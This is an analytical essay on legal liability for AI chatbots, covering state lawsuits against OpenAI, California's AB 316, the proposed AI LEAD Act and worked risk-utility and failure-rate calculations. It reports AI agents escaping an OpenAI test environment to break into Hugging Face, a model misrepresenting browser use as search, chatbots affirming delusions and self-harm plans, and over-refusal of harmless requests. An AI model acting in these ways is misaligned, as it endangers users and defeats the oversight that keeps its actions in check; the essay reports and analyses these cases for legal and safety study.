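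The failure rates in Florida's complaint come from outside studies that measured different things, and none is the share of ChatGPT conversations that endanger somebody. A study of several chatbots that the BBC took part in found errors in about 45% of answers about the news. In a test of ten chatbots by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark, nine (90%) supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month, and three (30%) supported "crossing into eternity with AI friends." These are percentages of the chatbots tested, not of ChatGPT's answers. Researchers also found that ChatGPT agreed with Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had broken modern cryptography, in 86% of their exchanges, but they studied his conversation because it had gone wrong.

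A medical study that Uthmeier cites is more relevant to random failures. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage to a chatbot in very similar messages. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The messages were not identical, so chance may not fully explain the different advice.

Uthmeier's allegations about testing are more specific: OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google by a day, evaluated the model for one week instead of months, and let Altman overrule staff who wanted more time. OpenAI's preparedness team later admitted that the process had been "squeezed". The admission is good evidence of haste, but the team assesses catastrophic risks, so more weeks of its work might not have revealed how GPT-4o responds to a suicidal teenager after months of conversation.

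Uthmeier also uses OpenAI's admissions. In 2023 the company reported that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes, and in April 2025 it conceded that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". These admissions help to show, in a design case, that harm was foreseeable and, in a deception case, that OpenAI knew its assurances were incomplete.

### Why a promise of safety changes the case

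Under Florida law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment. To prove deception, Uthmeier doesn't have to describe a safer ChatGPT or show that its risks outweigh its benefits. His claim of unfair practices, however, involves much of the risk-utility test, because it requires a substantial injury that the benefits don't outweigh and that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid.

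| Claim | What the state has to show | Value of a low failure rate to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The product was unreasonably dangerous | Considerable, though severity also counts |
| Unfair practice | Substantial, unavoidable injury that the benefits don't outweigh | Considerable, for the same reason |
| Deceptive practice | A statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Little, if the promise was specific |

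The medical study affects the design and false-promotion claims differently. According to Uthmeier, people who used AI got the wrong diagnosis as often as people who tried to diagnose themselves. OpenAI could cite that result in a design case, since a chatbot that leaves patients no worse off has done little harm. But Uthmeier accuses OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as a capable tool for managing health, and the same result suggests that this promotion was false.

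A low failure rate doesn't make a false promise true when the promise is specific. If a company advertises that its chatbot never discusses suicide methods with teenagers, one such conversation in a million makes the advertisement false. The failure rate does matter for a general promise such as "safe for teenagers", which is harder to disprove. Airlines call flying safe although planes occasionally crash, and hardly anyone is misled. Courts also tend to excuse vague boasts as "puffery", which may protect OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission".

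A company's promises about its procedures are the easiest to check. If OpenAI told the public that it tested its models thoroughly and then spent only a week testing GPT-4o, the statement may have been misleading even if GPT-4o had turned out to be harmless.

A deception claim also avoids several arguments that have complicated families' lawsuits. The claim is about the company's own advertising, so the court doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot is a product or whether its answers are speech. The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising. The state can also win penalties without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death, so Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts would be no defense.

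The penalty here grows with the number of people the promise reached, not the number of failures. Florida allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and Uthmeier says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion, however few of them ChatGPT had injured, though a judge would be unlikely to go that far.

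Deception law has a serious weakness as safety law, though, because a company can comply by promising less in its advertisements without making its chatbot any less dangerous. A company that never mentions safety has few statements to defend. Claims about omissions partly address this problem, since they can penalize a company for not disclosing a danger it knows about.

On September 28, 2026, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. He contends that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology, as Perry (2026) reports in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. His claims about the design would support these orders better than his claims about misleading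 advertising, because the usual remedy for a misleading advertisement is to correct it.

### Eight more states

Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, each in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Their legal claim is that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and didn't adequately disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless developers can show that the models share human values.

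The suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states therefore had reason to think this approach could win money.

OpenAI responded with a version of the imperfection defense, saying that it had built industry-leading protections for young users and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This is a reasonable start to defending the design, but it could hurt OpenAI against a deception claim. If OpenAI knew that its safeguards would sometimes fail, the states will ask where it disclosed this to parents.

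In September 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called perfection "impossible" but said that Adam Raine's death was avoidable, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

### California and the Hugging Face break-in

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a July incident in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got out of an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

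He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He says that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with models, and that it missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

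That number doesn't give a rate without the total number of tests. Eighty losses of control would be one in 100 if there were 8,000 tests, and one in a million if there were 80 million. Bonta may not know the rate either, since he says OpenAI refused to give him details of all the incidents. He may not need it for his deception claim, because OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and with constant oversight. If OpenAI learned of a two-day attack only from an outside company, its oversight was not constant, regardless of how rarely agents escape.

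Product liability law would fit this case badly because section 402A applies to sellers, and OpenAI had not sold the experimental models to anyone. Bonta instead uses California's unfair competition law and public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets officials stop activities that endanger the community, such as polluting a river. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

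Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing its dangers. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. In California, a judge must also weigh the harm against the activity's social usefulness, so OpenAI can argue that dangerous models need testing. Bonta's best answer is that he objects to the conditions of the tests, not to testing itself.

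OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be evidence that nobody has solved the problem, but it doesn't excuse telling the public that the tests were under control.

### AB 316 and the autonomous machine

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, applies when a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore could not defend itself by arguing that the agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative.

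The statute doesn't by itself make anyone liable. A plaintiff still has to prove everything the underlying claim requires, and the defendant may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI can still argue that Adam Raine would have died anyway, or that nobody could have expected a particular kind of failure. The imperfection defense also remains available, because a company that says no feasible design would have prevented an answer is defending its design rather than blaming the AI.

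Under AB 316, a banned excuse can be hard to tell apart from permitted evidence. Suppose a company says that its model gave a fatal answer by drawing a very unlikely word. AB 316 bars the argument if the company means that the model is responsible and the company is not. But the jury should hear it if the company means that the risk was one in ten million and too small to justify another safeguard. Bonta may also have trouble using the statute in his own case, since it refers to harm to the plaintiff and he is suing for the public.

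### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, a federal product liability bill for AI, on September 29, 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, which would settle the dispute that Judge Conway could only partly resolve in Garcia. Its very broad definition of an AI system covers software that makes predictions or recommendations by almost any computational method, which might include a simple credit-scoring formula.

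The bill defines a product's design to include its training data, its testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". Under this definition, Google could no longer argue that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuited to product liability. But the definition refers to the "usual result" of the development process, so a company might argue that an answer given once in a million conversations is not usual. The family would reply that the usual result is a model whose copies all have a one-in-a-million tendency to give that answer.

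For a design claim, the injured person would have to prove that there was a reasonable alternative design, much as under the Third Restatement. They would not have to prove this if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill doesn't define that term. The senators also copied the Restatement's malfunction doctrine.

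Plaintiffs may have another way to avoid the alternative design requirement. The bill attaches that requirement to claims that the developer failed to use reasonable care. A separate provision makes a developer strictly liable for a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if the developer took all possible care, and doesn't mention an alternative design. Plaintiffs would naturally sue under that provision, but a judge might read the requirement into it, since the requirement would otherwise have little effect.

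The senators' bill would also make a developer liable if its product didn't live up to a factual statement or promise about it and someone was harmed as a result. A family could rely on this rule after a single failure, without knowing the failure rate. Unlike a state's deception claim, the rule would let the injured person collect damages, but that person would have to prove that the failure caused the harm.

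Companies could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights, block access to a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. A clause forcing a family into private arbitration would probably be unenforceable. OpenAI could still use its terms to forbid conversations about suicide, but this would not protect it much because the strict liability provision covers foreseeable misuse.

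The bill defines harm to include injury to reputation, so Robby Starbuck could have sued under it over a defective product. But applying strict liability to false statements about a public figure would conflict with the Supreme Court's requirement of actual malice. The senators wrote in the bill that it does not implicate "expressive speech", but Congress can't settle that constitutional question by statute.

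### Objections and the bill's prospects

The bill has made no visible progress since the senators introduced it. BillTrack50 (2025) shows its last action as referral to the Judiciary Committee that same day, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still lists it as introduced. It will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

The bill's supporters include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Trial lawyers would gain business from the bill, but that doesn't make them wrong. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

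A narrower objection is to the last section of the bill, *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025), which would apply the new rules to any suit filed after enactment, even if the injury happened earlier. A company could therefore owe damages for a model it released when the law was different. The objection is strongest for the strict liability provision, because a company that failed to take reasonable care could already have expected to pay under existing negligence law.

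In *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks treating AI systems as products would prevent companies from claiming immunity under Section 230. That may be too confident, since the proposed bill never mentions Section 230.

### The senators' push in September 2026

In September 2026, after AI companies had disclosed several break-ins by their models, Senate negotiators from both parties discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). Their draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). AB 316 would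 be an obvious candidate for override, but the general consumer protection laws that most of the attorneys general are using might survive. By September 29 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

That day Hawley announced a separate bill, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that at a hearing the next day he said of AI agents that "they're a product", and that whoever makes one recklessly should be held responsible for the damage. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, so this standard is more lenient toward companies than the AI LEAD Act's. A company would seldom be liable for a rare failure that it had measured and worked to reduce. The standard could also reward a company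 for not measuring failures, unless the final text covers deliberate ignorance.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing tort law was flexible enough to cover AI, but urged them to adopt strict liability for developers. He warned that criminal hacking laws may not work well because they often require proof of intent. Two Republicans on the panel, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, worried more about falling behind China. The following month, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

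### The case against more liability

Critics of all these measures have a good argument that juries may give too much weight to one harmful conversation. Jurors in a chatbot trial read that conversation in full but learn about the million good ones only through a statistic from the company's expert. They may also punish a company for measuring its failure rate. In experiments that the economist Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to award more against a carmaker that had weighed the cost of a repair against the lives it would save. A chatbot company that measured its failure rate and launched anyway would look much the same to jurors. But juries don't always side with the injured, as Barker's first trial showed, and judges can reduce excessive awards.

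Differences between states are a weaker objection. Eight courts could reach eight different conclusions about the same advertisements, and a company that offers one chatbot nationwide may have to satisfy the strictest of them. Carmakers have faced the same problem for decades, and a chatbot company can change a filter for users in one state far more easily than a carmaker can change a car. The AI LEAD Act wouldn't end the differences, because it would let states keep stronger protections. Only a federal override of state law, like the one in the September draft, would end them, but a weak federal rule could leave injured people with less protection.

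The most serious worry is that companies will withdraw services that help people. Suppose a chatbot prevents 50 suicides a year and contributes to five. Its maker may have to pay for the five deaths but earns nothing for the 50 people it saved. The cheapest response is to refuse every conversation about suicide, which would result in 45 more deaths a year. Under the risk-utility test, a jury can count the 50 lives saved in the design's favor, and the maker must adopt a feasible safeguard if it would prevent some of the five deaths and still save most of the 50. Under strict liability for every death, the lives saved would not reduce the maker's liability.

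A court order can have the same effect. If Uthmeier succeeds in barring ChatGPT from serving minors, teenagers will lose its good answers along with its dangerous ones. Congress faced a similar problem when lawsuits drove vaccine makers out of the market. It responded by creating a fund that pays injured people without requiring them to prove a defect, but the AI LEAD Act includes no such fund.

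## A worked calculation: what scale changes in the risk-utility test

Under the risk-utility test, a jury compares the injuries that a safeguard would prevent with all its drawbacks, including the good conversations it would interrupt. No chatbot company has published all the figures needed for this comparison, so this example uses invented ones.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a year with distressed users. One in 10,000 fails, and 1% of the failures cause a grave injury, so there are 10,000 failures and 100 injuries a year. The company could add a safeguard that would halve both. If preventing an injury is worth $10 million, preventing 50 a year is worth $500 million a year. The safeguard would cost $50 million to build and would wrongly interrupt 1 million conversations, costing users $20 per interruption. The total cost is $70 million, so leaving the safeguard out looks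 like a design defect.

Now suppose the same chatbot has only 100,000 such conversations a year. It injures someone about once in ten years, and the safeguard would provide $0.5 million in benefits a year. Wrong interruptions would cost only $20,000 a year, but the safeguard would still cost $50 million to build, so leaving it out looks reasonable.

If the safeguard instead costs nothing to build but each wrong interruption costs the user $600, it does more harm than good no matter how many people use the chatbot.

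| Conversations a year | Cost per wrong interruption | Injuries prevented, in dollars | Building cost | Total cost of interruptions | Worth adding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $20 | $500 million | $50 million | $20 million | Yes |
| 100,000 | $20 | $0.5 million | $50 million | $0.02 million | No |
| 100 million | $600 | $500 million | None | $600 million | No |
| 100,000 | $600 | $0.5 million | None | $0.6 million | No |

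### Fixed costs and costs per conversation

The safeguard's benefit per conversation is 1/10,000 × 1% × 1/2 × $10 million, or $5. It wrongly interrupts one conversation in 100, so at $20 per interruption, the average cost is 20 cents per conversation. That leaves $4.80 per conversation toward the cost of building the safeguard, so the safeguard is worth adding once the chatbot has about 10.4 million such conversations a year. At $600 per interruption, the average cost is $6 per conversation, which exceeds the $5 benefit, so the loss grows with the number of conversations.

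Scale therefore matters because the cost of building the safeguard is fixed, however many people use the chatbot. In Hand's formula, PL rises in proportion to use, and so does the part of B that comes from wrong interruptions. A family's lawyer can cite 100 injuries a year and the company can cite 100 million conversations, but both numbers grow with use, so neither shows whether the safeguard was worth adding.

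Fixed costs are often a weaker excuse for a small company than the example suggests. If the safeguard lasts five years, the threshold falls to about 2.1 million conversations a year. A small company may also be able to buy a filter instead of building one, or use a model whose supplier already provides the safeguard for all its customers.

Even so, the result for the small chatbot is uncomfortable, because its users face the same risk per conversation as users of the large one. The consumer expectations test would probably treat the two chatbots alike, since what people expect of a chatbot hardly depends on how many others use it.

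### The whole product and the missing safeguard

The company might prefer to have the jury judge the chatbot as a whole. If each conversation is worth $20 to the user, the large chatbot does $2 billion of good and $1 billion of harm a year, for a net benefit of $1 billion. With the safeguard, it would do $1.98 billion of good and $500 million of harm. After subtracting the $50 million cost of building the safeguard, the net benefit would be $1.43 billion. The company is right that its chatbot does more good than harm, but leaving out the safeguard still wasted $430 million, as the family argues.

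Under the Third Restatement, the family's comparison is the relevant one because a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have made it safer. The whole-product comparison matters more when a state wants to bar some users from a chatbot, as Florida does with minors.

Comparing one safeguard at a time can also mislead a jury. After a death, the family will usually propose the safeguard that would have caught that failure, and nearly every such proposal looks cheap. But safeguards overlap. Suppose the company could add several, each costing $70 million and halving whatever failures remain. The first would prevent 50 injuries, the second 25 more, and the third 12.5 more. A fourth would prevent only 6.25, worth $62.5 million, which is less than it would cost. A chatbot with three safeguards would therefore still injure 12 or 13 people a year without being defective under this test.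 The jury has to start from the design the company sold, because measured against a chatbot with no safeguards, the fourth would appear to be worth $500 million.

### Averages and subgroups

A safeguard that fails the risk-utility test when applied to all users may still be worth adding for some of them. Suppose minors have 5% of the conversations but half of the failures. In the version with $600 interruptions, applying the safeguard only to minors would prevent 25 injuries, worth $250 million, and wrongly interrupt 50,000 conversations, at a cost of $30 million. The company would need to know which users are minors, and its mistakes would add to the cost, but the safeguard would still be worth adding unless they added more than $220 million.

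Averages can also hide a safeguard's weaknesses. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with a simulated teenager, using scenarios written by clinicians. It tested them with and without an instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. The instruction cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.

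These percentages show that a few added sentences can prevent many failures, and no company could argue that writing them costs too much. They also show that a company could report a large overall improvement while the danger behind most of the lawsuits stayed the same. They don't measure how often chatbots endanger real teenagers, because the scenarios are deliberately difficult and a missed or late response counts as a failure.

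Characteristics other than age also matter. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports that general-purpose chatbots produced an average of 6.8 "red flags" per test conversation with an elderly widow who had suicidal thoughts, compared with 2.5 for a young man. There were only ten trials for each combination of user and chatbot, so chance may explain part of the gap.

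The length of a conversation can matter even more. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three openly available models against a simulated user who kept pressing for specialized medical advice or dangerous information about weapons. Between 85% and 100% of the models' first replies were safe, but by the 51st reply only 15% to 44% were. A lonely teenager doesn't behave like this user, and a single automated classifier judged every reply. But in parts of the conversations the models' replies grew worse while the user's messages grew milder, which suggests that the models' own earlier concessions contributed. If that also happens with distressed users, a company could apply a strict safeguard only to long conversations, without affecting most users.

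### What a wrong interruption costs

When a safeguard is cheap to build, the result of the risk-utility test depends mainly on the cost of wrong interruptions. The safeguard in the example wrongly interrupts 20,000 conversations for every injury it prevents. If it costs nothing to build, it breaks even when each wrong interruption costs $500.

A cost of $20 might be right for someone who only has to rephrase a question, but everyone in the example is distressed. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which examines how users and mental health professionals experience refusals, warns that refusals can compound distress and make it harder to get care. If one wrong interruption in 20,000 led to a grave injury, the safeguard would cause 50 such injuries a year, as many as it prevented. A company that rejects a safeguard for this reason should have evidence about what happens to the people the safeguard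 interrupts.

The company can also lower the burden by interrupting people more carefully. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that instructions drawing on psychology improved the quality of models' refusals by 28.1% without making the models worse at other tasks. This figure measures the wording of refusals, so it doesn't show that users fared better.

The trade-off between harmful answers and over-refusal varies between models, although companies often argue that reducing one must increase the other. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that stronger safety training can make a model refuse innocent questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a process in the programming language Python. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 openly available models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how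 often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and complied with 0.30% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%.

A plaintiff could use such a comparison to argue that a safer design need not annoy more users. But it is weak evidence about rare random failures, because Al Hasan and Biswas set the temperature to zero and so saw only each model's most probable answer. When Angell and colleagues sampled the same Qwen model repeatedly, it eventually gave harmful answers to most of their requests.

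Over-refusal also affects some groups more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people, according to Al Hasan and Biswas, and a related model refused a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish. An average of $20 per interruption would hide that harm too.

### The rule of three

If a company tests its chatbot and finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of tests. If the chatbot fails at rate p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show a rate below one in a million, it needs about 3 million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one test fails.

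Drug makers use the rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial, and they can apply it separately to age and gender groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If minors made up 5% of the 3 million chatbot tests, the company would have 150,000 clean tests for minors, enough to show a rate below one in 50,000 for that group.

Published safety tests are far smaller. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 174. A model that failed once in 10,000 answers would pass that test 95% of the time. Clean results are better evidence about common failures, since 299 clean tests rule out a failure rate of 1%.

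The tests also have to be independent and representative. Benchmarks often contain many variants of the same request, and a model that handles one will probably handle the others. If each group had 25 variants with a correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's correction would make 3 million tests equivalent to about 880,000 independent ones. Unrepresentative tests are a worse problem, because no number of passed tests can put a limit on the failure rate among users whose messages look different. Kaur found that prompts within the benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled real users' queries.

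### Whether the company could have found the failure

The rule of three can also weaken a company's claim that it couldn't have found a failure before release. In the example, one conversation in 10,000 fails, so 30,000 representative tests would have had a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. At ten cents to run and grade each one, the tests would have cost $3,000. Even for a failure that happens once in a million conversations, they would cost $300,000, far less than the $50 million safeguard. The excuse becomes plausible at about one in a billion, when the tests would cost $300 million. Realistic tests of months-long conversations would cost far more than ten cents each, especially if clinicians had to grade them. But testing is a fixed cost, so this excuse too gets weaker as the number of users grows.

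It also expires soon after release. The large chatbot has about 274,000 conversations with distressed users a day, so within 11 days it would have a 95% chance of producing at least one instance of a failure that happens once in a million such conversations. The small chatbot would take 30 years to reach the same chance. A large company that monitors its conversations can therefore learn quickly about failures that its tests missed, provided it can recognize them.

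OpenAI has tried to get similar information before release by taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write another (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). Its forecasts of 20 kinds of bad behavior were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that one deceptive habit, using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times as common after release as forecast. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A million replays would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

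Outside experts can also use the method. When OpenAI used 100,000 public conversations instead of its own recent data, its average error grew only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An injured person's expert could therefore produce a useful estimate if the court gave the expert access to the model.

For rarer failures, engineers need methods that don't wait for the failure to occur by chance. One such method, from Angell and colleagues, is to sample from an altered, less safe model. It requires the model's weights, and they have tested it only on single replies. They also estimated that Phi-4's chance of answering one sexist request harmfully rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 when another AI model rephrased the request.

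In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, though only for single tokens in very small models. They found that some methods tend to overestimate, and that the best method depends on whether an underestimate would be worse than a false alarm. A company that relies on such an estimate in court should have to disclose whether its method tends to overestimate or underestimate. When Jones and colleagues forecast the riskiest query in a large deployment, their method's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

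Most of this research appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so OpenAI has a better excuse for missing a very rare failure than a company releasing a chatbot in December 2026 would have. The public still can't check the actual rate for self-harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data on how many conversations a year include an AI system encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. A court would have to get that number from the companies.

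### Putting a price on a life

Economists derive a figure like $10 million for a grave injury from what people pay to avoid small risks, and don't mean it as the price of a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation has recently valued preventing a death at about $13 million when deciding whether safety rules are worth their cost.

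This method works poorly for suicidal users, because someone who wants to die might pay nothing to avoid the risk. It would be better to ask what the same person would pay when well. Adding up dollars also hides who bears the loss. In the example, a million people lose $20 each so that 50 others can avoid a grave injury.

A low price can decide the answer in advance. In a 1973 memorandum on fires in rollover crashes, Ford valued a death at $200,000, a figure that came from the government. It calculated that an $11 repair to each of 12.5 million vehicles would cost about $137 million and prevent only $49.5 million in losses. At $10 million each, the 180 deaths in that memorandum would come to $1.8 billion, more than the repair would have cost even after adjusting for inflation. (The $11 was a cost per vehicle, so the number of vehicles made no difference to Ford's answer.)

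A jury often doesn't need to put an exact dollar value on preventing an injury. For the large chatbot, if each interruption costs $20, the safeguard costs $1.4 million per injury prevented, so anyone who values preventing an injury at more than that will want it. For the small chatbot, it costs about $1 billion per injury prevented, and almost nobody would want it. The result is close only when each interruption costs $600. The safeguard then costs $12 million per injury prevented, so a juror who values preventing an injury at $13 million would want it and one who values it at $10 million would not. Jurors in such a case could set aside dollar values and decide whether preventing one grave injury justifies wrongly interrupting 20,000 distressed people.

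### Proving that the safeguard would have saved this person

Even if the design is defective, each plaintiff must prove that the defect more likely than not caused the injury. In the example, the safeguard would have saved exactly half of the 100 injured people, and nobody knows which half. Each can show only a 50% chance that the safeguard would have prevented the injury, which isn't enough, so all 100 could lose and the company would pay nothing. If the safeguard would have saved 51 people, all 100 could win, and the company would pay for all 100 injuries, including the 49 that the safeguard wouldn't have prevented.

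Courts could avoid this jump by awarding damages in proportion to the probability. Each of the 100 would then receive half the full amount, and the company would pay $500 million, the value of the safeguard it left out. Some courts allow something similar when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of survival. In Herskovits v. Group Health (1983), the Supreme Court of Washington let a family sue over a late diagnosis that had allegedly cut a man's chance of surviving lung cancer from 39% to 25%. But courts have mostly confined this approach to medical cases, and Florida has rejected it even in those cases.

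In California, a plaintiff could try to shift the burden of proof on causation to the company. In Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and no sign saying so, and nobody saw how it happened. The Supreme Court of California required the motel to prove that its violation hadn't caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A family could make the same argument against a chatbot company that left out a monitor, though the argument is weaker if the full transcript survives.

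The transcript may help the family more than any rule about the burden of proof. A safeguard that works half the time on average may catch some kinds of conversation nearly always and others almost never. Engineers can test the proposed safeguard on the dead user's own conversation, whereas nobody can test an alternative drug on a patient who has died. If the safeguard intervened before the fatal answer in 900 of 1,000 runs, the family could show a 90% chance that it would have intervened, rather than relying on the 50% average. The company could still argue that the user would have ignored the interruption or gone to another chatbot. The jury would have to judge that from what the user wrote and what friends and relatives remember.
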